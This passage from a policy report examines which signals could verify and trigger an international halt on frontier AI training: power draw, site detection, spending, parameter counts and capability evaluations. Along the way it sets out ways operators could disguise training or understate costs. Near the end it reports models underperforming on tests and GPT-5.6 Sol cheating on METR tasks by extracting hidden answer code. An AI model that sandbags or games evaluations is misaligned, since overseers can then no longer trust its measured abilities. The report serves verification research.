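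They also tried four disguises, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. At those rates, the 90-day example run would take roughly 125 to 290 days. They tested each disguise against a classifier trained on the others, which caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth, which updates only a small fraction of the model's parameters in between other work, was caught 48 to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. That disguise also restricts what the model can learn, so the evader ends up with a less capable model as well as a slower run.

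Both classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a model only to recordings of permitted work, so that anything unfamiliar would set off an alarm. The inspector then doesn't have to anticipate every way of disguising training. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

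The method depends heavily on good recordings. If the inspectors forget to record an idle chip, the monitor sounds an alarm almost constantly whenever the chip is idle, so they will notice the mistake. But if the operator slips some training into the recordings, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of trouble. If each of 32,000 chips had its own monitor with the same false alarm rate, there would be about 3,600 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would probably have to look for alarms that many chips raise together.

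### One meter for the whole site

Inspectors are more likely to get permission for a meter on the building's power supply than for a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test whether such a meter could detect training. The power draw of a real training run rises and falls in a rhythm, which drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested. Tests that look for a fixed frequency caught 98% of training in five-minute recordings when the rhythm was steady, but as little as 23% when it drifted.

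Their method follows the rhythm as it moves. It divides the recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = (sum of the contrasts along the path - total size of the frequency jumps) / number of frames.

Contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the power at a frequency and the median power across the search range. A drifting training rhythm gets a high score because the path can follow it with small jumps. Random fluctuations get a low score because no gradual path stays on their peaks.

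This method caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Electricity companies' billing meters typically record consumption about every 15 minutes, so they would miss the rhythm.

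Of eight disguises, only large variations in the amount of work per training step hid much training from the method. The most effective version concealed training in 73% of five-minute recordings without slowing the chips. But the model learned less from each piece of data, and in a small experiment the developer needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. Combining the recordings from one day caught 87% of these disguised runs and falsely flagged about one in a thousand sites that had no large training run. Nearly all of the other 13% would have escaped even a longer test, no matter its length, because their scores were too similar to those of ordinary work.

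A halt needs a low false-alarm rate. The detector's rate of one in a thousand is much better than the 5% assumed earlier, and would produce only 0.2 false alarms on average across 200 honest sites. But Kimpson and colleagues got that rate from simulated sites, without measurements from a real multi-chip facility. They point out that batch processing or equipment with a similar cycle can also set off the detector. It also can't distinguish a permitted small run from a forbidden large one, and it doesn't cover training whose chips work out of step. Large batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the signal, although inspectors could place another meter between the batteries and the chips. The 93% figure comes from a model with only 30 million parameters, so the penalty for a frontier model could be quite different.

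### The Texas pause and self-supplied power

A recent Texas rule based on electricity was meant to protect the grid and household bills, not to address the risks of AI. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centers seeking to connect to the state's grid (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator, ERCOT, paused its first group study of large power users the same day, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. It also stopped granting approval for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on.

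A 75-megawatt threshold would do little to limit training. The example run needs only 45 megawatts, and a 74-megawatt site could finish it in about 55 days.

The pause also worked through grid connections, so it did not directly restrict a data center that generated all its own electricity. A later order temporarily closed much of that gap. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt permits for data centers, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). Gas turbines need air quality permits, so this order also affected sites with their own power plants. The regulator was issuing permits again by November 16, but no notice lifting the grid pause had appeared by November 28, so a self-powered project now seems to face fewer obstacles than one that needs the grid.

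It is hard to tell whether the pause has pushed developers toward generating their own power. Some were already doing so to open sites sooner, and Stargate Abilene has gas turbines, so an increase this autumn would not by itself show that the pause caused it. Abbott has also said he wants to encourage data centers to bring their own generating capacity. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on data centers when she takes office in January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. If the moratorium covered the buildings themselves, developers could not avoid it by generating their own power.

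Data centers that generate their own power make grid records incomplete for monitoring a treaty, but large sites can still be detected. Epoch's analysts identified the turbines at Abilene in satellite images, and they expect almost every self-powered site to connect to the grid eventually.

The Texas records also suggest that planned power is a poor indicator. In August, the queue for grid connections reached an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026). The Texas grid's record demand is a little over 90 gigawatts. ERCOT has since excluded 373 projects totaling 302 gigawatts from its group study. Many of these projects will never be built, so a trigger based on requests would fire constantly. The audit relies partly on what companies report, and 93% of them had answered ERCOT's questions by November 5.

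### How small a site could stay hidden?

The largest data centers are almost impossible to conceal. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares Stargate Abilene's future electricity needs with the consumption of Seattle's population. Rahman concludes that frontier-scale data centers can't be hidden, but that clusters below the strictest proposed registration limit would escape thermal and electrical detection.

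Mid-sized sites are harder to detect. Epoch AI warns that it may miss sites under 100 megawatts, and estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%. The remaining sites aren't necessarily undetectable, because Epoch concentrates on large, mostly American ones. But some designs are harder to recognize. One of Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of chips, yet it has no obvious cooling fans outside.

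On this evidence, outside analysts would probably find an undeclared, purpose-built site of about 100 megawatts or more, but could easily miss a site half that size. This is a rough judgment, since nobody can count the sites that analysts have missed. The table applies this judgment to clusters of H100s, using the example run's assumptions.

| Site power | H100 chips | Compute in 90 days | Compute in two years | Would outside analysts find it? |
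|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 megawatts | 320 | 10^24 FLOP | 8 x 10^24 FLOP | Very unlikely |
| 5.5 megawatts | 4,000 | 1.2 x 10^25 | 10^26 | Unlikely |
| 45 megawatts | 32,000 | 10^26 | 8 x 10^26 | Uncertain |
| 100 megawatts | 71,000 | 2.2 x 10^26 | 1.8 x 10^27 | Probably |

The strictest published treaty proposal would ban pre-training above 10^24 FLOP. A cluster drawing less than half a megawatt could reach that in 90 days, so searching for power use and heat would not enforce the ban. The same search is more useful against a run of 10^27 FLOP, which draws about 450 megawatts if it lasts 90 days and about 55 megawatts if it lasts two years.

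Intelligence agencies can probably find smaller sites than Epoch can. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal undeclared data centers by their heat, and agencies can combine images with intercepted messages and informants' reports. But a 5-megawatt site gives off no more heat than many ordinary factories, so agencies would need some other reason to look at it. Newer chips will make sites harder to find. If capacity per megawatt rises 2.7-fold by 2028, the 90-day example run will need about 17 megawatts instead of 45.

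## Could spending or revenue serve as the trigger?

A cluster of 4,000 H100s gives off no more heat than an ordinary factory, but it costs about $200 million, so financial records might reveal projects that satellites miss. Companies also already keep careful accounts for tax authorities and investors.

### From spending to revenue in American law

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and also passed a compute limit. The bill would have required developers to calculate that cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), so a company that owned its chips would have used the same prices as one that rented them. Developers could have estimated the cost in advance, and they would have had to, because the bill required a way to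 shut a model down to be in place before training began.

However, the cost was whatever the developer "reasonably assessed" it to be. Only developers above the limit had to hire outside auditors, so one that wrongly placed itself below the limit would have faced no routine audit.

New York's RAISE Act also began with a spending threshold. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total, including over $5 million on one frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Counting total spending makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting work among several cheaper models. The original law also covered distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million, according to JD Supra.

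New York dropped the spending limit before it took effect. The amended law applies to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls this limit identical to the one in California's SB 53 and says enforcement will start in January 2027. Illinois chose the same figure in SB 315, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks from January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

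The revenue limit in these laws determines which developers have extra duties, while a compute limit determines which models count. This sensibly spares small companies, but revenue would be a poor trigger for a halt. A startup could raise billions of dollars and train a frontier model before it had sold anything. Under these laws, a company that earned $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. A revenue trigger would also give developers a reason to keep their strongest models in-house, where outsiders know least about them.

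*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The agency must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Revenue does well on all three criteria for a company with audited accounts, but it is a poor measure of what a model can do.

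These laws also give developers little reason to manipulate their revenue. The amended RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

### How much did GPT-4 cost?

A spending limit needs a rule for what to count, and the choice can change the result by a factor of 20. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of GPT-4 and other models in several ways. Their preferred method counts only the value that the hardware loses during training, since the developer can use it again afterwards, and then adds electricity. The hardware part is approximately

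value of each chip at the start x (chip-hours / 8,760) x 0.32,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The factor of 0.32 reflects how quickly chips lose value as better ones appear.

| What the GPT-4 figure includes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Hardware's loss of value in the final run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Final run at cloud rental prices | $78 million |
| Hardware's loss of value over all experiments and training | $90 million |
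| The same, plus electricity and research staff | about $140–190 million |
| Purchase price of the hardware | $800 million |

The rental figure comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024*. The fourth row follows from Cottier and colleagues' finding that hardware made up 47 to 64% of total development costs for the four models they examined in detail. A $100 million limit would have allowed GPT-4 under the first three definitions and stopped it under the last two.

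The choice of method can even change which of two models counts as more expensive. Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million by the first method, less than GPT-4, but $191 million at rental prices, more than twice as much as GPT-4. Google trained it on its own chips, which are cheap for Google to make but not for customers to rent. A limit of $35 million by the first method would have stopped only GPT-4, while a limit of $100 million by the second would have stopped only Gemini Ultra.

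Experiments are hard to classify. Cottier and colleagues estimate that total development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run. The developers of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 63% of their compute on smaller models. If only the final run counts, a developer has some freedom to decide which work to classify as research.

Staff costs are also uncertain. The researchers assumed that a typical contributor to GPT-4 spent about 20% of a full-time job on it, with a plausible range of 5 to 80%. Across the four models, staff accounted for 29 to 49% of development costs when company shares were counted and 19 to 33% when they weren't. If the rule counted only salaries, a company could lower its reported total by paying people in stock.

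DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known example of a low training cost. DeepSeek put the cost at about $5.6 million, or 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Adding experiments, using the range given above, would raise the figure to between $7 million and $22 million. Buying the 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million at the $30,000 commonly quoted for an H100. All of these figures are below $100 million, although DeepSeek reported results comparable to GPT-4o's.

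Independent estimates of training cost are too imprecise to settle the matter. Cottier and colleagues checked their methods against OPT-175B, a Meta model whose training log records both the hours used and the hourly cost. The cost calculated from the log is $1.98 million. Their rental method gave $1.5 million, and their preferred method gave $700,000, about a third of the recorded cost. They expect their preferred estimates to be accurate only within a factor of three or four for models trained on ordinary AI chips, and within a factor of five for those trained on Google's chips.

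### The same run gets cheaper

Even with an agreed accounting rule, the cost of a run changes with the price and age of the chips. The example run costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, but if rental prices fell below about $1.45, the same run on the same chips would cost less than $100 million.

Suppose instead that the developer owns its chips, and that each cost about $50,000, as Rahman's estimates for dispersed training imply. By the formula above, the chips would lose about $127 million of value during the run if they were new when it started, and about $67 million if they were two years old, even though the model and the compute would be identical.

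A spending limit loosens faster than a compute limit because computation also gets cheaper. The depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use implies that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year. A model that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in two years.

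SB 1047 would have raised its dollar limits each year with consumer prices. That was reasonable for a rule meant to spare smaller companies, but a halt would need the limits to move the other way. The leading developers' spending has grown by about 2.4 times a year since 2016, according to Cottier and colleagues, so a fixed limit would catch more of their largest runs. The capability allowed below that limit would still keep growing.

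### How Chinese firms responded to a spending limit

The best evidence on how companies manipulate a spending threshold comes from Chinese tax records. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies InnoCom, a program that taxed the corporate income of qualifying high-tech firms at 15% instead of the standard 25%. After a 2008 reform, large firms had to spend at least 3% of their sales on research and development (R&D) to qualify, while medium firms had to spend 4% and small firms 6%.

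The records covered about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. In 2011 firms clustered at exactly the limit for their size and not at the limits for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms already paid low taxes before the reform and showed no clustering then, but they clustered at 3% after the reform took away that advantage. The researchers estimated that the tax cut raised reported R&D in 2011 by about 25% among the large firms that might have responded to it, 17% among medium firms and 10% among small ones.

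Some of this R&D was other spending that firms had relabeled. Chinese accounting rules place R&D within administrative expenses, which also include office equipment and business travel. Other administrative expenses dropped sharply at each limit. For large firms the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues used a model of how firms choose between real research and relabeling to estimate that relabeled expenses made up 24.2% of all reported R&D, not just of the increase.

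The 24.2% figure depends on that model, because nobody inspected the individual expenses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may really have moved money into research or started counting research they had previously overlooked. But the sharp drops at three different limits would be hard to explain without a lot of relabeling.

Under a halt, developers would instead want to underreport their training. If a developer could hide the same share of its costs, it could spend $130 million and report just under $100 million. By the scaling formula used for compute limits, the additional 30% of compute would lower the model's loss by only about 4%. Relabeling costs on this scale would help a developer much less than waiting for cheaper chips would.

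AI developers could probably relabel more of their spending than the Chinese firms did. An invoice for 10,000 rented chips doesn't show whether the chips trained a model or answered customers' questions. The Chinese firms relabeled spending even though they had to apply to the InnoCom program and undergo a special audit. They had only a lower tax rate to gain, while a developer facing a halt could lose its whole project.

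The clustering would be less useful for detecting manipulation of an AI limit. It stands out among 300,000 firms, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and if two of them reported $95 million, it could be a coincidence.

Still, the study gives some support to sharp limits. In its simulations, when relabeling was common, a limit could encourage real R&D at lower cost to the government than a tax credit for every firm. Relabeling was harder because auditors could concentrate on the smaller number of firms that claimed to have passed the limit. In a halt, inspectors would instead have to look at developers that claimed to be below the limit, and they would need some other indicator to decide which were large enough to matter.

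### Why money works worst between states

A spending limit depends on training having a price, but a state program may never buy anything on a market. Costs can be hard to estimate even for Google, which publishes audited accounts. Google rents out some of its own chips but has never sold them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what each one cost. For the fourth generation, they estimated about $2,200 from manufacturing costs and about $12,100, more than five times as much, from the prices of comparable chips. They settled on about $5,200.

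A state that makes its own chips could set their price however it liked. Cottier and colleagues estimate that manufacturing an H100 and its share of a server costs about $8,700. If a state-owned factory supplied chips at that price, the loss of hardware value in the example run would fall from $127 million to about $22 million, and the state would stay under a $100 million limit without falsifying anything.

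Subsidized hardware and labor matter much more than subsidized power. Electricity made up only 2 to 6% of development costs in the four models, so a government that supplied it free would barely change the total. Governments can assign scientists to a project at salaries far below Silicon Valley's, and converting those salaries into dollars lowers the project's apparent spending further.

A government can also obscure a project's total cost by dividing it among a ministry, a state-owned cloud company and several universities, and by keeping the military part secret. SB 53 and the laws modeled on it add up the revenue of companies under common control, but that test is hard to apply to a state, which may control much of its economy. A rival could demand to see the accounts, but they would reveal much else about the government's military and industry.

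The parties could avoid arguments about prices by fixing a standard charge for each chip-hour, much as SB 1047 used market averages. But spending would then be the number of chip-hours multiplied by a constant. Heim and Koessler list as an advantage of training compute that it already rises in proportion to the cost of the computing. Inspectors would have to verify the chip-hours to verify the dollar figure, and would then learn little more from it.

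### What money can still reveal

Financial records are more useful for finding chips than for measuring training. A new cluster for the 90-day example run would cost about $1.6 billion. Both the buyer and the seller record a purchase that large, and the payment usually passes through a bank. In China, invoices from business partners limited firms' ability to invent research expenses, which is probably why firms relabeled other real expenses as research instead. A developer that wanted to hide a chip purchase would similarly need the seller to cooperate.

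Chip smuggling shows how far that protection falls short. By the median estimate, the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 would be worth about $4 billion at $30,000 each. That much trade must have left many financial traces, yet outside analysts could give only a very wide range for the number of chips. Intelligence agencies can see bank transfers that those analysts can't, but they would need cooperation from banks in the countries the money passed through.

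Revenue is harder for a commercial company to disguise. Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms had misreported sales to qualify for the tax cut, although reporting lower sales would have raised their ratio of R&D to sales. They suggest that invoices from business partners make sales harder to misreport, and that managers don't want to report poor sales because sales are a measure of their performance. A company with outside investors has an even stronger reason to report its full revenue. If investors value it at ten times its revenue, hiding $100 million of sales would reduce its value by about $1 billion.

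That protection does not apply to a military laboratory, which needs neither customers nor shareholders. Between states, then, the most practical use of financial data is to help inspectors decide where to look. A few inspections are much more likely to catch a secret run if they go to the right site, and an unexplained payment for several thousand chips could help identify that site.

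## What does a model's size show?

Unlike a limit on spending, a limit on the number of parameters does not depend on prices or accounting rules. The model's design determines this number, so a developer knows it before training starts, and anyone with a copy of the model can count the parameters exactly.

### Why size looked like a good indicator

Size also used to track capability fairly well. Under the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, training compute rises with the square of size, so someone who knows one can work out the other.

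Two official texts define categories of AI model partly by parameter count. Recital 98 of the EU's AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, treats "models with at least a billion of parameters" as general-purpose if developers trained them on a large amount of data, according to a question-and-answer page from the European Commission. Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), covered models with "at least tens of billions of parameters" that also performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. A model with 5 billion parameters would have fallen outside that definition however dangerous its abilities.

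In practice both governments relied on compute. The order's reporting duty began at 10^26 operations. In its guidelines, the Commission replaced the billion-parameter criterion with one of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that the Commission treats compute as a combined measure of a model's size and its training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters, though not as an absolute rule.

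That conversion implies far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Using 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters would take about 17 trillion tokens, or 17,000 per parameter. With the same compute and 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 29 billion parameters.

A size limit would encourage developers to train small models on far more data than is ideal. In Rahman's simulation of dispersed training, overtraining a model of 180 billion parameters with 10^26 useful operations gave the equivalent of about 2 x 10^25 FLOP, roughly five times what the rule of thumb assigns to a model of that size. A size limit would therefore make a developer waste a lot of compute without holding capability at the level the limit suggests.

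### Total and active parameters

A traditional "dense" model uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, called experts, and a routing component picks a few experts for each token. For example, Mistral Small 4, from the French company Mistral, has 128 experts and uses four per token. Only 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters are active for any one token.

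The gap between total and active parameters is just as wide in much larger models. Mistral (2026) lists its Large 4 model, released in November, at 1.05 trillion total parameters and 52 billion active ones. In *Large 4*, Gerke reported about 49 billion active parameters for the October preview. Even for a published model, then, a treaty would need a rule about exactly what to count.

Training compute depends mainly on the active parameters. If Mistral had trained Large 4 on 20 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, the run would have taken about

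6 x 52 billion x 20 trillion ≈ 6 x 10^24 FLOP.

Training a dense model with 1.05 trillion parameters on the same data would take about 1.3 x 10^26 FLOP, 20 times as much. The first run would fall below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, while the second would exceed both that threshold and California's.

The table applies two illustrative limits, 500 billion total parameters and 100 billion active parameters, to four models. The figures for Large 3 are from Mistral (2025).

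| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Over the total limit? | Over the active limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 405 billion | 405 billion | No | Yes |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 6 billion | No | No |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | Yes | No |

The two limits give different results for every model except the smallest. A limit on active parameters would be weaker, because developers are already increasing total parameters faster than active ones. Between Large 3 and Large 4, Mistral increased the total by 56% and the active count by 27%.

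Total parameter count predicts what a model knows better than active parameter count does. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested how many obscure facts language models could recall. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explained 41%. This makes sense if the experts not used for one token store facts that the model needs for another.

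A limit on total parameters would also require inspectors to decide when several models behind a common router count as one large model, since a developer could describe them as separate products.

### Shrinking a model after training

Pruning removes parameters that contribute little to a model's output, and is often followed by further training to repair the damage. Heim and Koessler rated size lower because of pruning, but they relied on a 2023 survey that predates all the Mistral models above, and they call their discussion of size preliminary. It is therefore unclear how much a developer could prune from a frontier model before it lost dangerous abilities.

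Pruning would matter less if a treaty counted a model's largest size at any stage, because the developer has to train the large version before pruning it. The parties would also need to count parameters that a developer adds partway through training, as in model expansion. Inspectors could enforce such a rule only if they had access to the model during training, because the finished model would give them no direct way to tell how large it had once been.

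Lower-precision storage keeps every parameter but records each one with fewer bits. It leaves the parameter count alone and shrinks the file:

file size in bytes = parameters x bits per parameter / 8.

Large 4 would take up about 2,100 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* lists the sizes of several compressed versions.

| Bits per parameter | Size by the formula | Size of the published files |
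|---|---|---|
| 4 | 525 GB | about 610 GB |
| 2 | 263 GB | 302–378 GB |
| 1 | 131 GB | 233 GB |

The files are larger than the formula predicts, presumably because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. Even so, a 2-bit version would fit on a single high-end desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory.

These figures measure the storage saved but not the ability lost. Lautier notes that there is no public measurement of what the 1-bit and 2-bit versions lose. Mistral recommends an 8-bit version of Small 4 for best accuracy and warns users of the 4-bit version to expect worse results on long inputs. A trillion-parameter model compressed to fit on a desktop computer may therefore be less capable than the original.

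### Small new models and large old ones

Developers can also get more ability from fewer parameters through better data, better training methods or distillation. Li describes research on a "Densing Law", under which capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects.

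The example fits a slower rate better than the law's rate. At one doubling every 3.5 months, a tenfold reduction in size would take about a year. If it took three years, the doubling time was about 11 months. MMLU is also a public test, so developers can tune their models for it. But even the slower rate would be a serious problem for a size limit, because after three years a limit of 500 billion parameters would allow roughly the capability that had once required 5 trillion.

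Ability can also change a great deal while size hardly changes. The preview of Large 4 scored 28% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. The version released after three more weeks of reinforcement learning scored 41%, according to Lautier. Large 4 is about one and a half times as large as its predecessor, but Mistral reports that it scored 59.9% on Automationbench, a test of multi-step tasks, compared with 6.3% for the previous model. Gerke cautions that independent tests have yet to confirm these results.

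Li argues that factual knowledge is different because a model can't work out an obscure founding date by reasoning and has to store it. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models recalled almost no more facts than older ones of the same size. Scores rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Densing Law would predict about 1.3 points a month. A tenfold increase in size added about 16 points.

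Size therefore remains a fair indicator of how much a model has memorized, but memorization is probably not the ability that matters most for a halt. A model that can search the internet can look up many of the facts it doesn't store, and developers seem to be fitting the skills needed to write software or automate research into smaller models.

### Estimating the size of a closed model

When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numerical values of its parameters), anyone can count the parameters. Most leading models are closed, and their developers rarely disclose the count. Heim and Koessler rate size highly for external verifiability, but that rating is much more apt when the weights are published or an inspector has a copy than when an outsider examines a closed model.

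Outsiders can estimate a model's size from the price and speed of the developer's service, though Li says this leaves more than a twofold uncertainty. Two newer methods rely on what the model has memorized.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size by giving it short fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Hamlet* and the Bible, and asking for the next word. Larger models tend to remember more of these texts. When the size of each of 19 dense models of known size was predicted from the other 18, every prediction was within a factor of two of the true size. For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a lower bound. The bound was correct for all 16 such models tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For one Xiaomi model with a trillion parameters, the bound was 111 billion.

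Li estimates a model's size by asking it 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, removing the ambiguous ones, and comparing its score with those of 93 open models of known size. The estimates have a 90% range of about a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The table compares the two methods on four closed models.

| Model | Nikolić's lower bound | Li's estimate | Li's 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
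| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion–5.1 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 766 billion | 240 billion–2.5 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion–3.4 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion–6.9 trillion |

The bounds don't contradict the estimates, but they are too loose to confirm them. Li estimates that GPT-4.1 is the largest of the four, while Nikolić's lower bound for it is about a quarter of the one for Opus 4.6. A treaty limit of one trillion parameters would fall within all four ranges. Li's estimate for GPT-5.5 would be clearly over that limit, at 4.7 trillion with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

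Both methods also work only if the developer isn't trying to hide the model's size. Nikolić says so and doesn't claim that the method would resist deliberate concealment. Li's estimates can fall sharply even by accident. The estimate for Claude Opus dropped from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, both without extended reasoning. Li attributes this to the newer model declining more questions, not to a smaller model. Since 16 points on the test correspond to a tenfold difference in size, fairly modest changes in how often a model answers can change the estimate a lot. A developer could therefore lower the estimate by making its model more reluctant to answer trivia, with little loss of dangerous capability.

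The size of a secret model is even harder to determine because outsiders can't query it. Inspectors would need access to the weights, which are among a developer's most closely guarded secrets. If the parties had already agreed to let inspectors re-run samples of training on a trusted cluster, as Baker and colleagues suggest, reporting the parameter count along with the cluster's verdict would take almost no extra work.

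### What size is still good for

A model's size determines the minimum memory needed to hold it, and therefore the minimum number of chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Large 4 would need at least 27 of them at 16 bits per parameter, or at least eight for the 610-gigabyte version. Mistral recommends four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips for that version.

Training needs several times more memory than this, because the chips also have to store corrections and other running totals for each parameter. A very small cluster therefore can't train a trillion-parameter model, which is why Rahman recommends a memory limit on unregistered clusters. But developers use far more chips than the minimum that memory requires. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips. The number a developer needs depends mostly on the amount of data and the time available.

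The active parameter count also helps in checking a declared training run. An inspector who knows it and the number of training tokens can work out the expected compute and compare that with the recorded chip-hours. A developer that trained a dense model with a trillion parameters but declared only 52 billion active ones would have to explain about 20 times as much computation as its declaration implied.

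## Can capability evaluations be trusted to set off a halt?

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, which an inspector could only guess from its parameter count.

### The case for testing ability directly

States would agree to a halt because they fear what future models could do, and evaluations are the only one of the six indicators that measures what models can do. Unlike limits on compute, power and spending, a threshold based on evaluations also doesn't loosen as technology improves. A model that can do a week of a programmer's work is equally capable whether its training took 10^26 operations or 10^24.

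Evaluations can also detect abilities that a model gains from tools, which a compute count leaves out. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did much better with tools, and suggests supplementing compute figures with automated and expert testing.

Capability evaluations measure only part of the risk a model poses. Heim and Koessler point out that the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well others can defend themselves. They add that a list of tested abilities can look complete when it isn't. A halt triggered only by abilities on the list would not respond to a dangerous one that was left off.

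### When the developer wants a low score

Companies normally try hard to get high scores. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on a set of puzzle games. Staff then read through records of the games and found that the testing software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Changing these two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

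Under a halt, a company close to the limit would have had no reason to investigate the low score. It could have reported the score without falsifying anything, since the official test did produce it.

Developers usually have to give up money, time or capability to stay under the other limits, but a developer that runs its own tests may give up nothing to stay under a limit on test scores. A careless test is cheaper than a thorough one and leaves the model unchanged. In the earlier example, a 25% chance of detection was enough to deter an evader. Deterring an evader that spent nothing and kept the model's full value of $10 billion would take a 50% chance of the same $20 billion penalty. Detection would also be harder, because an inspector would have to show that a better test would have given a higher score. A low score is much weaker evidence than a high one, because models sometimes underperform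 on purpose and developers could arrange for them to do so.

Customers provide some protection because they will discover abilities that a company has understated. As with revenue, this doesn't help with a military laboratory or a model that a company uses only for its own research.

Even an honest tester has trouble proving that a model lacks an ability. If a model fails a task in all of n independent attempts, the tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3/n. After 100 failures, the true rate could still be 3%, and a user who tried 100 times at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation applies only to the instructions and tools the tester used, and Heim and Koessler note that slight changes in the wording of a request can change the results a lot.

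### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, reports a "50% time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 software tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more.

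METR fits a curve to the model's results and reads the horizon from it. A simple curve of this kind is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts. The last column uses an illustrative limit of 40 hours, or one working week.

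| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Halt at 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | No |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Yes |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range | Yes |

In January, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about 13 months, but here the entire difference came from the scoring rule.

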